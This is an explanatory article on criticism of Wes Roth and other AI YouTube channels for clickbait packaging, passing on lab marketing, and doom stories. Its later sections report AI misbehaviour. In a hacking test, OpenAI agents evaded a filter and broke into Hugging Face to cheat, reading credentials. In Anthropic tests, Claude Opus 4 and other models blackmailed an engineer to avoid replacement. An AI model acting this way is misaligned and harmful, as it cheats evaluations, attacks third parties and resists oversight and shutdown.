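# Criticism of Wes Roth and AI news channels on YouTube for hype and sensationalism

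## Wes Roth's channel and how YouTube rewards titles and thumbnails

Wes Roth is a US-based YouTuber who covers artificial intelligence (AI) news. His channel belongs to a genre that grew quickly after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A presenter goes through the latest product launches, research papers and rumours, often several times a week, for viewers who mostly do not work in the field. Critics accuse such channels of hype, meaning that they present developments as larger, more certain or closer than the sources support. Much of the criticism is about titles and thumbnails, the still images that represent videos in YouTube's lists. Together, the title and thumbnail are called a video's packaging, and packaging that wins clicks by exaggerating, misleading or withholding the point is called clickbait. Critics also say that the channels repeat the marketing of AI labs such as OpenAI,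 Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and that they promote stories of AI catastrophe. Defenders answer that the channels bring a fast-moving subject to ordinary viewers, and that the videos are more careful than their titles.

### The channel and its audience

Roth opened the channel on 1 June 2020, according to *Wes Roth YouTube Channel Stats* (2024), a page from vidIQ, which sells analytics to YouTubers. On 22 December 2024 the channel had 232,000 subscribers, 401 videos and 27.5 million views, or roughly 69,000 per video. Roth was then uploading about five videos a week, averaging nearly 23 minutes each. At that pace 401 videos take about a year and a half, so either Roth uploaded far less often in the early years or he has removed older videos.

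The newest published count gives Roth more than 293,000 subscribers, but it is now most of a year old. It comes from *17 AI YouTubers We're Actually Watching Right Now, 2026*, an early 2026 guide by ATAK Interactive, an agency that sells AI and marketing services. The channel gained 19,000 subscribers in the thirty days before vidIQ's count but only about 61,000 in the following year or so, which makes December 2024 look like an unusually good month. Views vary even more sharply, with vidIQ recording about 15,000 on 1 December 2024 and 255,000 on 13 December.

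vidIQ also estimates that the channel earned between $14,000 and $42,000 a month. That range deserves little weight. Each of the daily estimates equals the day's views multiplied by the same two rates, about $4.95 and $14.84 per thousand, so the estimate is really a count of views in dollars. It contains nothing about Roth's actual advertising income or contracts.

On the channel's front page, Roth offers "the latest AI news, emerging tech and artificial intelligence breakthroughs" and lists subjects including robots, self-driving cars, brain-computer interfaces, Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The standard text under the videos invites viewers to "get ready for the rollout of AGI", or artificial general intelligence, which is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. The word "rollout" suggests a product already on its way, but researchers and companies have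 no agreed definition of AGI, so it could mean quite different events.

That text accompanies Roth's *Google Agentspace JUST WON the AI Game* (2025), a 17-minute video from April 2025, and his *Manus is out of control* (2025), published a month earlier. Manus is an AI agent that was then open only to people on a waiting list. The Manus video lasts more than 44 minutes, and its description links to a game website and a course that the agent had built, so viewers could inspect the results. A repost by the Lifeboat Foundation preserves a title from January 2025, *Researchers STUNNED As AI Improves ITSELF Towards Superintelligence* (2025). Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything. The description under that title credits the pseudonymous essayist Gwern and links to a discussion on LessWrong, a forum for debating AI and its risks.

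Roth also hosts an interview show, *Wes and Dylan*, with another AI presenter, Dylan Curious. In the show's description on the podcast directory Podder, they promise conversations with "top experts, researchers, and builders" in AI, robotics and biotechnology. In *Dylan Curious & Wes Roth Podcast*, Dylan Curious lists "Why ASI Will Outthink Humanity" (ASI is artificial superintelligence), from 30 June 2025, and an episode on Tesla's robotaxis from the next day.

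Roth's channel is middling or small among comparable channels. Matt Wolfe, who has more than 800,000 subscribers according to ATAK Interactive's guide, covers new tools and runs a directory of them. Matthew Berman, who has more than 540,000, publishes five or six videos a week, tests new models soon after release and has interviewed Google's chief executive. AI Explained has more than 400,000 subscribers, and its presenter, Philip, reads the research papers and tests the companies' claims. Show notes from AI Explained on MyPodcastData link to many newspaper reports, researchers' posts and original benchmark results. TheAIGRID, another AI news channel, is in neither that guide nor an earlier one, Skim AI's *Top Ten AI YouTubers You Need to Follow in 2025*. Between the two guides, Berman's subscriber count rose by about 60%, from 338,000, and Roth's rose by about 39%, from 211,000.

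### How packaging turns into income

A view on YouTube usually begins with a thumbnail on the home page, beside another video or in search results. YouTube calls each display of a thumbnail an impression. It chooses which videos to show based partly on the viewer's history and partly on how each video has performed so far. It groups performance into appeal (whether people click), engagement (how long they watch) and satisfaction (based on likes, dislikes and surveys).

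Click-through rate measures the appeal of a video's title and thumbnail by the share of people who click after seeing them. Half of all channels and videos have a rate between 2% and 10%, according to YouTube's *Impressions & click-through-rate FAQs*. The rate depends heavily on where the thumbnail appears. People who search want something specific and click readily, while people browsing the home page have many videos to choose from. A news channel must rely largely on people who are browsing, since few people search for a story they have not yet heard.

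If the first viewers click and keep watching, YouTube offers the video to more people. YouTube's *Decoding CTR & impressions in your Analytics* gives the example of a video that first gets 10,000 impressions, mostly among loyal fans, and a click-through rate of 9%. A week later it has 100,000 impressions and the rate has fallen to 3.5%, but views have risen from 900 to 3,500. Growth comes from reaching people who don't already follow the channel, and they are less likely to click. In this example, the 90,000 additional impressions produced 2,600 views, a rate of just under 3%.

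YouTube's *Thumbnail & title tips* recommends that thumbnails for casual viewers show emotions anyone can relate to, "like a shocked face", so a creator who uses an astonished face is following the platform's advice. On the same page, YouTube tells creators to limit capital letters and to be accurate, because viewers may stop watching if they find that a title misrepresents the video. But its example of limited capitals is "Our KIDS Built A ROBOT!", and Roth's "STUNNED", "ITSELF" and "JUST WON" follow much the same pattern. YouTube also advises using a uniform style for titles and thumbnails so that viewers recognise a channel's videos at once.

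Once people watch, a channel can earn money from both YouTube and sponsors. YouTube pays creators 55% of its net revenue from advertisements on their videos' pages, and 70% of net revenue from paid channel memberships and viewers' tips. It also shares subscription revenue when members of its Premium service watch. Videos of eight minutes or more can carry advertising breaks in the middle, and Roth's average video was nearly three times that long. Sponsors pay the creator directly for a message in the video, and a larger audience is worth more to them. Sponsorship can matter a good deal even for a specialist show. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Marcus Abramovitch, who helps the funding platform Manifund choose projects, credited the interview show *Cognitive Revolution* with about $500,000 of revenue over two years from sponsors and YouTube views.

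In a hypothetical example, YouTube shows a video's thumbnail 100,000 times. If a more sensational title and thumbnail raise the click-through rate from 4% to 6%, the same video gets 6,000 views instead of 4,000. If YouTube's net advertising revenue were $10 per thousand views, the presenter's 55% share from the extra views would be only $11. The larger benefit is that YouTube shows a video more often when it performs well, and a presenter who uploads five videos a week can get that benefit with each one.

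YouTube's testing tool compares titles and thumbnails by watch time, so whether louder packaging performs better depends on what people do after they click. A creator supplies up to three titles, three thumbnails or three combinations of the two, and YouTube shows them to different viewers at the same time for up to two weeks. YouTube's *A/B test titles & thumbnails* explains that everyone then gets the version with the highest watch time, or the version the creator uploaded first if there is no clear winner. The tool originally covered only thumbnails; Bizz Buzz's *YouTube Introduces A/B Testing for Video Titles and Thumbnails* (2025) reported that YouTube added titles that December.

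The exact yardstick is watch time per impression, according to PPC Land's *YouTube expands A/B testing to include titles alongside thumbnails*. That quantity is the click-through rate multiplied by the average time each viewer stays. Adding viewing times to the invented example gives three cases:

| Invented case | Showings | Click-through rate | Views | Minutes per view | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
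| Plain packaging | 100,000 | 4% | 4,000 | 8 | 32,000 |
| Louder packaging, viewers stay | 100,000 | 6% | 6,000 | 8 | 48,000 |
| Louder packaging, viewers leave early | 100,000 | 6% | 6,000 | 5 | 30,000 |

The louder version loses the test in the last case, despite getting 2,000 more views than the plain one. It would tie if its viewers watched for an average of 5 minutes and 20 seconds. A title that raises clicks by half therefore wins as long as it reduces viewing time per click by less than a third.

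YouTube's rules restrain only the kind of clickbait that makes people leave. The company warns that clickbait videos tend to have short viewing times and that its system therefore recommends them less. This reasoning makes sense, but YouTube gives no figures with the warning. Clicks, viewing time and likes also don't directly measure accuracy, so someone who believes an overstated title and watches for twenty minutes looks the same as a well-informed, satisfied viewer. Creators can also get around the restraint by testing titles and thumbnails with outside tools, many of which, YouTube notes, pick the winner by click-through rate alone. Nothing published shows which tools Roth uses, if any.

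How much of a video people watch also matters, because a presenter may correct an excited title partway through. Abramovitch assumed, from conversations with creators, that the average viewer watches about a third of a video. One creator replied that people watched about 40% of a good 12-minute video of his, but only 12% of his most popular podcasts. If the one-third figure applied to Roth, the average viewer would see seven or eight minutes of a typical video and miss any later qualification.

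YouTube has since made packaging easier to produce. *Made on YouTube 2026* (Stout, 2026) reports that the company has built AI into drafting videos and into making and testing thumbnails. *New YouTube guidelines are looking to end AI slop and clickbait traps* (Pal, 2026) describes tighter payment rules from July 2026, under which YouTube withholds money from "inauthentic content" made with little effort, much of it by AI. Although Pal's headline mentions clickbait, the rules mainly target mass production rather than presenters who talk through the news for twenty minutes under exaggerated titles.

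### The two camps and the published record

The critics are mostly engineers, technical viewers and independent technology writers. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Influencers From the Post-ChatGPT Era* describes a class of presenters drawn to AI by ChatGPT's success, seeking money, attention or business. World of Weird Things' *why social media can't stop hyping a.i* (2025), by a writer with a long career in technology, blames social media's aversion to expertise, AI companies' own hype and the fear of automation. In *How I make thumbnails for YouTube*, Jeff Geerling, who makes videos for a technical audience, calls the competition that followed the introduction of custom thumbnails "a race to the bottom" and observes that technical viewers dislike feeling "bamboozled". All three write about a genre or a platform rather than about Roth.

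The defenders include creators, viewers who want a quick briefing, and consultants who recommend the channels to business clients. Some critics partly agree with them. The Algorithmic Bridge welcomes that AI influencers reach people who would otherwise hear nothing about the subject. The two channel guides praise Roth most warmly. ATAK Interactive compares his coverage of AI to a financial analyst's coverage of company earnings and recommends it to anyone with 20 minutes a day, but the same guide dismisses most AI channels for "recycling the same news with the same clickbait". Skim AI credits him with "critical analysis" and "sophisticated technical breakdowns". Both companies have a commercial interest in AI, and neither guide checks any of Roth's claims, so the guides are good evidence that some professionals find the channel useful but not that it is accurate.

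Beyond such guides, little has been written about Roth. No major news outlet appears to have profiled him, and no researcher appears to have studied the channel. Abramovitch's analysis of the minutes people spend on AI safety videos does not mention him in its text. The remaining sources are mostly statistics, reposted titles and descriptions, and secondhand summaries. One summary, *AI Researcher SHOCKING "Singularity in 2025 Prediction"* (2025), appears on a blog about AI in higher education and takes its heading from Roth's video. It relays a forecast by the AI commentator Alan D. Thompson that the singularity, a runaway acceleration of technology, might begin in mid-2025, but does not assess how well Roth handled the forecast.

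Comments on Reddit, Hacker News or X could show how individual viewers reacted, but a few angry or grateful posts cannot show how common either reaction is. Roth's own videos are better evidence because anyone can compare a title with what he says in the video and with the source he links.

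## Do exaggerated titles and thumbnails mislead viewers?

Most people who see a video's title and thumbnail never watch the video. At typical click-through rates, at least 90 of every 100 showings end without a click. Some of those people scroll past without reading, and one person may see the same thumbnail several times. But someone who reads "AGI ACHIEVED" and moves on has been given that claim as news and won't hear any correction Roth makes in the video.

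### What the critics object to

Most published criticism of exaggerated titles and thumbnails is about YouTube as a whole, not about Roth or AI news. One complaint is that a channel that constantly sounds alarmed can't show viewers which stories matter. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model did far better than earlier models on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published by ARC Prize, which runs the test, calls the result "a genuine breakthrough". Roth called it a "BOMBSHELL" in his title. Less than four months later, in the title of a video about Agentspace, a Google product for businesses, he said it had "JUST WON the AI Game". Anyone who saw only the titles would think the Agentspace story was at least as important as the o3 result.

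Exaggerated YouTube thumbnails are older than the AI news channels. *Your Pretty Face is Going to Sell* (2018), an essay published by the San Francisco Museum of Modern Art, describes an arms race in which each trick loses its power as others copy it, so creators try something more extreme. Its main example is "YouTube Face", the exaggerated look of disgust, anger or ecstasy on a thumbnail, which the essay calls clickbait in human form. Seven years later, *MrBeast just found a way to make YouTube thumbnails even more obnoxious*, in the design magazine Creative Bloq, complained about an epidemic of gobsmacked faces and raised the concern that an AI tool from YouTube's biggest star would let anyone produce them.

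Such faces can also signal a reaction that the video doesn't contain. The board-game publisher Stonemaier Games wrote about a viewer who had started to unsubscribe from channels whose videos they liked, because the hosts' shocked or horrified expressions often didn't match the opinions in the videos. A reader commenting on that post compared a video called "I hate this game", which is the rant its title promises, with a mild, informative review presented as a question about whether to throw a game in the trash. The reader argued that the second video is more useful but also more dishonest.

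The usual defence of AI news channels, that their videos are more careful than their titles, implies that the titles misdescribe the videos, and the mismatch is worse when the video is calmer.

### The case for getting the click

Defenders answer that a title is meant to draw viewers in and that the video supplies the facts. They also argue that an accurate title is no help if YouTube doesn't show it to anyone. Geerling points out that very few people now browse YouTube through their subscriptions, so even subscribers may not see a new video unless enough people click on it and keep watching. He thinks mild clickbait is good as long as it doesn't deceive and still conveys the video's central ideas. Derek Muller, who runs the science channel Veritasium, writes in the description of *We Need To Talk About Clickbait* that titles and thumbnails play a "huge role" in a video's success or failure.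 Tubefilter's *YouTube Thumbnails* quotes PewDiePie, for years the site's most popular individual creator, as saying, "If you don't do it, you're not going to get views."

Creators may fear that avoiding clickbait will keep their channels small. In another comment under the Stonemaier Games post, a board-game reviewer who had refused to use clickbait for seven years said they had just passed 2,000 subscribers and that most of their videos struggled to reach 100 views. The reviewer blamed their titles and thumbnails. That may be right, but many small channels with loud thumbnails also fail to grow, so one creator's experience isn't enough to show the cause.

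Roth reportedly makes the same argument. According to an April 2026 guide to technical YouTube channels, he "openly admits" that his "outrageous" thumbnails are clickbait that "work", and his talk on camera is "measured and chock full of facts". The admission is unconfirmed. The guide appears to be machine-compiled, quotes only single words of the admission, and gives no date or occasion for it. It's also unclear who called Roth's talk measured. Even if the guide is right, "work" presumably means that the thumbnails attract clicks, which doesn't show whether they mislead viewers.

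A better defence is that regular viewers have seen "SHOCKING" hundreds of times and read it as "new". This is plausible for adjectives, since a viewer can ignore "SHOCKING" and still know what the video is about. It is less plausible for factual claims such as "AGI ACHIEVED", which have no obvious milder reading.

### Roth's titles and what lies behind them

The title of the o3 video began with "AGI ACHIEVED" and then called o3's beating ARC-AGI a "BOMBSHELL". The claim about ARC-AGI was fair, if sensationally worded. Given a very large amount of computing power, o3 scored 87.5% on a private set of the puzzles, above ARC Prize's 85% target. But "AGI ACHIEVED" treated success on the test as achieving AGI. ARC Prize had rejected that inference in its announcement, writing that passing the test "does not equate to achieving AGI".

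Mainstream coverage also used AGI to attract clicks, but more cautiously. The headline of Goldman's (2024) Fortune article, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’*, included the question "Is this AGI?" In the third paragraph, François Chollet, who created the test, answers no. Readers who saw only the headline would at least have known that the matter was open.

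In one small documented case, the claim spread without the video. *AGI ACHIEVED* (2025), a post on a blog about AI in higher education, reproduces Roth's title above a summary written by Google's Gemini model. The summary opens by falsely stating that OpenAI "announced that it had achieved artificial general intelligence". The error could have come from the title, from something Roth said, or from Gemini itself. Still, a reader of the blog would find the false claim in both the heading and the text, and would have to play the video or look elsewhere to learn that it was wrong.

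Taken literally, Roth's "Researchers STUNNED" title means that several researchers were astonished by AI that was already improving itself, but the description reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation credits only the essayist Gwern. Roth may well name others in the video, but the description doesn't show whether he does, because apart from one link it is the standard text he puts under many videos. The description of Lifeboat Foundation's *Google Deepmind’s VIDEOGAME AGI?* is also standard text. That title continues with "the REAL reason" for Veo 3, Google's video generator. The question mark softens the claim about AGI, but "REAL reason" suggests a hidden motive, and the description explains neither the claim nor the motive.

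Machine-written summaries of two later videos allow their titles to be compared with their content. The summaries misspell names, so they are a better guide to the topics than to Roth's exact words or tone. In the first video, "Google's SHOCKING 'POST AGI' paper...", Roth explains how a Google DeepMind paper defines intelligence, according to Video Highlight's *Google's SHOCKING "POST AGI" paper*. He then describes four possible routes from human-level to superhuman AI: more computing power and data, new training methods, AI that improves itself, and groups of AI agents working together. He also covers obstacles, including shortages of data and money and physical limits such as the speed of light. He relays forecasts of superintelligence within a decade or two, but also asks viewers whether they think AI might level off at human ability. The title describes the video reasonably well. Its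 only exaggeration is the word "SHOCKING", though a hurried reader could take "POST AGI" to mean that AGI has already arrived.

The second video, from February 2026, is called "it JUST happened". The title doesn't identify a subject, and no single event in the video corresponds to "it". Video Highlight's *it JUST happened* lists warnings from AI researchers, a fall in share prices, a viral essay by the entrepreneur Matt Shumer, and a website that an AI agent built for Roth in about four hours while he slept. Roth compares the moment to the early weeks of Covid, when a few people on the internet saw what was coming. He concedes that people still have to guide the agents, and he doubts that AI can yet run a highly profitable business on its own. Still, the video is about as dramatic as its title.

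Roth's writing also suggests that his excitement isn't just put on for thumbnails. In 2023 Microsoft researchers published a paper arguing that OpenAI's GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI. In *Sparks of AGI*, an issue of his newsletter, Roth called it "a big deal" and warned that "most people are asleep at the wheel", before signing off as Wes "Don't Panic" Roth. He quoted the researchers as saying that the system could reasonably be viewed as "an early version" of AGI, but their sentence reads "an early (yet still incomplete) version". Defenders expect the content to supply that kind of qualification. Roth also told readers in a hurry to watch at least the first few minutes of his video, so any caveats should come early.

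### What experiments on headlines show

No published experiment tests AI news videos, but psychologists have studied how misleading headlines affect people who read the whole article. In *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (2014), Ullrich Ecker and colleagues gave people short articles whose headlines either matched the main point or stressed a minor one. One article reported that burglaries had risen slightly in the past year after a long decline, and its misleading headline mentioned only the rise. Misleading headlines on factual articles affected what readers remembered, but readers could still draw sensible conclusions. On opinion pieces, the headlines affected readers' conclusions too. Readers who saw a headline suggesting that genetically modified food was risky expected more harm from the food than the article justified.

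In a second experiment in the same paper, a headline about one person in a story changed readers' impressions of a photograph of someone else in the story. Both results suggest that the content doesn't fully correct the impression a headline gives. Participants in these experiments had the full text, while YouTube viewers often leave long before the end of a video. But the participants were reading unfamiliar articles in a laboratory, and a regular viewer of Roth's may have learned to distrust his titles.

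Later work suggests that clickbait style does less damage. Kevin Munger and colleagues (2020), in *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines on Polarization, Trust, and Learning*, recruited one group through Facebook advertisements aimed at clickbait fans and another through an online job site. They randomly assigned people to read either clickbait or traditional headlines. The clickbait had no measurable effect on information retention, trust in the media or hostility towards political opponents. However, the headlines were political, and people saw them only briefly. The study also measured trust in the media generally, so it can't show how years of titles with words like "SHOCKING" affect trust in one presenter.

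The two studies are compatible. Ecker and colleagues tested headlines that misled readers about an article, while Munger and colleagues tested headlines that used emotion to attract readers. Together they suggest that a false or one-sided claim does more harm than emotional wording. By that standard, "AGI ACHIEVED" is a worse title than "Google's SHOCKING 'POST AGI' paper", though both use capitals for emphasis.

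There is also good evidence that emotional wording has a small effect on clicks. The news site Upworthy used to show different headlines for the same story to randomly chosen readers. In *Negativity Drives Online News Consumption*, Claire Robertson and colleagues (2023) analysed about 105,000 of these headlines, which had drawn 5.7 million clicks from more than 370 million showings. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%. That is a relative increase, so a rate of 4% would become about 4.09%. Words expressing sadness increased clicks, while positive words and words expressing fear reduced them. The experiments measured clicks on written headlines, not viewing time or what readers believed afterwards.

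### Do shocked faces attract viewers?

The evidence on faces is much weaker. Lennox Saint, who makes videos about using AI for business, had an AI model classify 727 thumbnails from podcaster Chris Williamson's channel. Saint (2026) then compared the top and bottom tenths by views per day. A "forced shock" face appeared on 67% of the worst performers and 56% of the best. Saint concluded that a calmer, determined expression works better and said the result had "zero ambiguity".

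Each tenth contains about 73 thumbnails, so the gap is about eight images. If shocked faces made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. More than half of the best performers also had a shocked face.

Even a larger gap would prove little, because nobody assigned the expressions at random. Saint notes that Williamson's viewers come for the guests, and a famous guest can raise a video's views whatever the host's expression. Full-length episodes also got about 50% more views per day than clips, so if the clips had more shocked faces, those faces would be associated with fewer views even if they had no effect. An interview channel's audience may also want different things from an AI news channel's audience. Saint similarly tells creators not to copy Williamson's rules blindly.

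Direct tests of different thumbnails on the same video avoid most of these problems. *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails* describes such tests at AI in Context, a YouTube channel about AI and its risks. The team found that large text worked well, graphs were "surprisingly strong", and the host's face helped "but not always". They sometimes stop a test early when one version is clearly losing, so these findings are practitioners' rules of thumb rather than firm results. Still, they suggest that an AI channel can attract clicks without showing an astonished face.

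### Does YouTube leave creators a choice?

AI Explained is a counterexample to the claim that YouTube forces creators to exaggerate. It advertises itself as "hype-free" on its podcast page and, by the latest published counts, has over a third more subscribers than Roth.

AI Explained still uses teasing titles. *You Are Being Told Contradictory Things About AI*, from December 2025, plays on the viewer's sense of being misled. But the channel also promises eight examples in the title, and the episode compares rival claims about jobs, progress and self-improvement, with nearly twenty links to sources. The title of *AI Agents Take the Wheel* goes on to name the three systems it covers. In the opening seconds, the presenter, Philip, says that he has read all three papers and that whether the systems live up to the hype is "another question".

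AI Explained also uses AGI to bait viewers. It titled a February 2025 video "AGI: (gets close), Humans: 'Who Gets to Own it?'". "Gets close" is a bold judgement, but a weaker claim than "ACHIEVED", which Roth had used less than two months earlier.

AI Explained shows that a channel can attract a large audience without the loudest titles, but not that Roth could switch without losing viewers. It has other attractions, including Philip's own benchmark. Careful channels that failed, like the board-game reviewer with 2,000 subscribers, are also hard to notice. A louder title may well bring either presenter more views on a given day, and creators can check this for each video with YouTube's testing tool.

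Channels under pressure to write attention-grabbing titles can still choose which claim to emphasize. Roth's o3 title already included the dramatic and largely accurate news that a model had beaten a test on which earlier models had scored close to zero. He could have put that in capitals and left out "AGI ACHIEVED".

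## Does the coverage repeat company marketing and stories of doom?

A video with an accurate title can still mislead if the presenter believes everything in the press release. Critics say AI news presenters pass on AI labs' announcements unchecked, treat AGI as already here or about to arrive, and turn safety research into frightening stories. Here too, the detailed criticism isn't about Roth himself, so a fair test of whether it applies to him has to use the kind of material he covers and the little he is on record as saying.

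### Passing on a lab's announcement

A lab's announcement is a primary source, because the lab built the model and ran the tests. The document released with a new model can exceed a hundred pages, and few viewers have time to read it, so a presenter who reads and explains it does them a service. The charge of repeating company marketing is fair only when the presenter adds nothing that the lab left out.

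OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 shows how much there can be for coverage to add to a company's claims. On its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, the company calls the model the most intelligent and best aligned in the world ("aligned" means it acts as people intend). It reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test from ARC Prize.

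OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further when he briefed reporters. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that the company isn't officially calling the model AGI. Android Authority's headline attributes the belief to "one of its founders", while Axios' headline has OpenAI itself welcoming readers to the AGI era. A president's personal opinion doesn't commit the company, so a headline from a professional newsroom, not a YouTube channel, left out part of the caveat. Axios included it a few lines into the article.

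The ARC-AGI-3 score also depends on the test setup. In November, ARC Prize verified a score of 100% for an updated model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup. A presenter who quotes the 99.9% from the launch page should tell viewers which setup produced it.

Without a transcript, it is unclear whether Roth covered the launch this way or what he made of Brockman's remark. Viewers can check any video about Astra for both caveats.

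### How a warning can also be an advertisement

Critics can accuse the same channels of both flattering AI companies and frightening people about their products, because a lab that warns about its own model is also telling the public how capable the model is. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it considered the model so powerful that it used Level 3 of its four-point risk scale for the first time, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025). Level 3 means "significantly higher risk", and Anthropic added safety measures accordingly. Sixteen months later, Android Authority listed Astra's "Critical" cybersecurity rating, OpenAI's first, among the launch's highlights.

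The Brazilian programmer Fabio Akita argues in *You're an Idiot if You Believe the Misleading Ads from OpenAI, Anthropic* that the more dangerous a product seems, the more valuable its maker seems. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and in Akita's view, declaring AGI and predicting catastrophe both help sell that stock. A presenter who repeats a lab's warning in an awed voice may therefore be spreading its marketing and a story of doom at once. Roth's title *Manus is out of control* similarly makes a product demonstration sound like a safety incident.

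By Akita's argument, though, both reassurance and alarm sell the product, so nothing a lab could say would count against the theory. It's more useful to ask what a lab loses by issuing a warning, and whether anyone outside the lab can confirm the warning.

The break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, is hard to dismiss as either marketing or a story of doom. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills behind a filter that was supposed to keep them off the open internet. The agents found a flaw in the filter, worked out that Hugging Face probably held the answers to their test, and broke in to get them. According to Akita's summary of the two companies' reports, the agents ran code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one, copied four private code repositories and read 956 stored credentials. OpenAI called it its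 worst security failure to date, which is unlikely to help its marketing, and Hugging Face reconstructed the attack independently.

Akita still considers the episode hype, because people had left the filter weak and the permissions too broad, and because Hugging Face is "a website that hosts files". The points about human error are fair, but a presenter who made only those points would badly understate an intrusion of that size. Viewers also need to know that the AI escaped and attacked a company while cheating on a test, and that account is dramatic enough without exaggeration.

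### From a blackmail test to a podcast title

Claude Opus 4 was also the subject of one of the most repeated safety stories of 2025. In one test, Anthropic gave the model fictional emails about its creators and told it that another system would replace it. The emails mentioned an engineer's affair, and the model tried multiple times to blackmail the engineer to avoid being replaced. Fortune's Beatrice Nolan (2025) kept the most important caveat, describing the test as fictional in both the summary and the second paragraph.

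Anthropic followed up in June with a study of models from several companies. Software developer Simon Willison quotes the company as explaining that it deliberately built scenarios in which models had "no other way to achieve their goals". The models preferred ethical options when these were available. The results show what models may do when they lack such options, not what they usually do.

AI Explained was one of two presenters who took the study to a wider audience. He opened *When Will AI Models Blackmail You, and Why?* by telling viewers that language models "won't typically blackmail you". In the next sentence he said that all the models were capable of it and that Anthropic had no clear plan for removing the behaviour. This opening half-minute was both alarming and informative. The video also has chapters on whether the models realised they were in a made-up scenario and whether better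 instructions would fix the problem.

The title of data scientist Jon Krohn's *AI Agents Blackmail Humans 96% of the Time* is wrong because it omits the test conditions. Each blackmail rate in Anthropic's chart comes from 100 runs of a simulated scenario, so a rate of 96% means that a model resorted to blackmail in 96 of those runs. Krohn also introduced the research as "groundbreaking and frankly disturbing", which is a reasonable opinion of it.

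The same study led to a careful video and a misleading title within weeks. No transcript of a Roth video about it is available, so it is unclear which of the two he came closer to. The comparison does counter the defence that safety research is inherently frightening and that presenters only report it, because Anthropic's caveat takes a few seconds to say and AI Explained included it in the first sentence.

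### Roth on doom

Roth has discussed AI catastrophe at length, but the written sources list the questions without his answers. In October 2025 he and Dylan Curious appeared on *Doom Debates*, a podcast whose stated mission is to raise awareness of "imminent extinction from AGI". In *Wes & Dylan Join Doom Debates*, host Liron Shapira (2025) calls their show "better than mainstream media". Shapira had already discussed his own fears on their channel. The episode's timestamps include a question about the guests' "P(doom)", the probability they give to an AI catastrophe, and a closing segment of about two minutes in which Roth gives his view of AI safety warnings.

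The exchange shows that Roth gives doom narratives a hearing and that at least one committed doomer likes the result, but not that Roth agrees with Shapira. Besides extinction, the episode covered a proposed treaty on AI, hunger strikes outside AI companies and the risk of authoritarian governments using AGI.

Another article suggests that not all of Roth's worries suit the labs. *This AI Glitch Exposed A Scary Truth* reports that Roth and Dylan Curious fear people could lose a great deal of freedom in the name of safety if a handful of companies controlled all the most powerful AI. If the article is right, Roth was criticising an arrangement that would favour the leading labs, which a presenter who merely recited their warnings would be unlikely to do. However, the article is a weak source because it appears to be machine-written and its "scary truth" starts from Roth mispronouncing the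 word "reliability".

### Who pays for the coverage

Some critics suspect that presenters are paid to be enthusiastic. AI companies do pay some independent commentators for their time. Willison (2025) disclosed that OpenAI invited five developers to its headquarters before GPT-5 came out. They signed confidentiality agreements and video releases, and were paid for a couple of hours while a professional crew filmed them trying the model. OpenAI's film of the session later appeared on YouTube.

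That film showed independent experts reacting to an OpenAI product in a setting OpenAI had arranged. The experts may have meant everything they said, but OpenAI chose whom to invite, and reviewers who value early access have a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Willison's disclosure lets readers take that into account, and viewers should expect the same disclosure from any presenter with a similar arrangement.

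Campaigners who want to restrain AI labs also fund coverage. In 2025 the popular science channel SciShow released an episode about AI, hosted by Hank Green and sponsored by ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. Another YouTuber accused SciShow of lying in a response video. He said the episode wrongly compared AI's development with that of atomic power, misled viewers about safety tests, and passed too quickly over present-day harms such as disinformation. He called the sponsor's message industry propaganda, arguing that talk of extinction distracts the public from holding companies to account.

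That theory resembles Akita's and has the same weakness. ControlAI wants governments to stop companies from building their most ambitious products, so anyone who says its message is industry propaganda needs to show that the industry benefits more from the fear than it would lose from the restrictions. The complaint about present-day harms is stronger, since a sponsor can influence what an episode leaves out without adding anything false. Even some viewers who disliked the SciShow episode weren't convinced by the reply. One objected that it accused SciShow of lying but relied mainly on its author's opinion of how fast AI was improving.

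No source shows that Roth has taken money from an AI lab or a campaign group. *This AI Glitch Exposed A Scary Truth* says he rarely uses a script except for sponsored segments. This implies he has sponsors, but none are named. A known sponsor would only be a reason to check the related claims more carefully.

### Is AGI already here?

Roth's o3 video in December 2024 was titled "AGI ACHIEVED", and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has made the same claim at least twice in 2026. Akita recounts that the podcaster Lex Fridman proposed defining AGI as an AI that could start, grow and run a technology company worth a billion dollars, and Huang replied, "I think we've achieved AGI." Huang later repeated the claim on X in connection with Astra, which OpenAI had trained on roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's chips. The AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive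 to say so.

OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly used another definition in a contract, under which AGI is a system that can generate about $100 billion in profit. Both definitions measure business success, but a system could conceivably meet only one of them. A presenter can fairly report Huang's opinion as news, but viewers learn very little from hearing that AGI has arrived unless they also hear which definition the speaker is using and what the speaker sells.

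Roth has sometimes been more cautious than Huang. In his February 2026 video, he reportedly doubted that AI could yet run a highly profitable business on its own, which is close to the test Huang thought AI had passed. But Roth uses the word "rollout" for AGI in the standard text under his videos.

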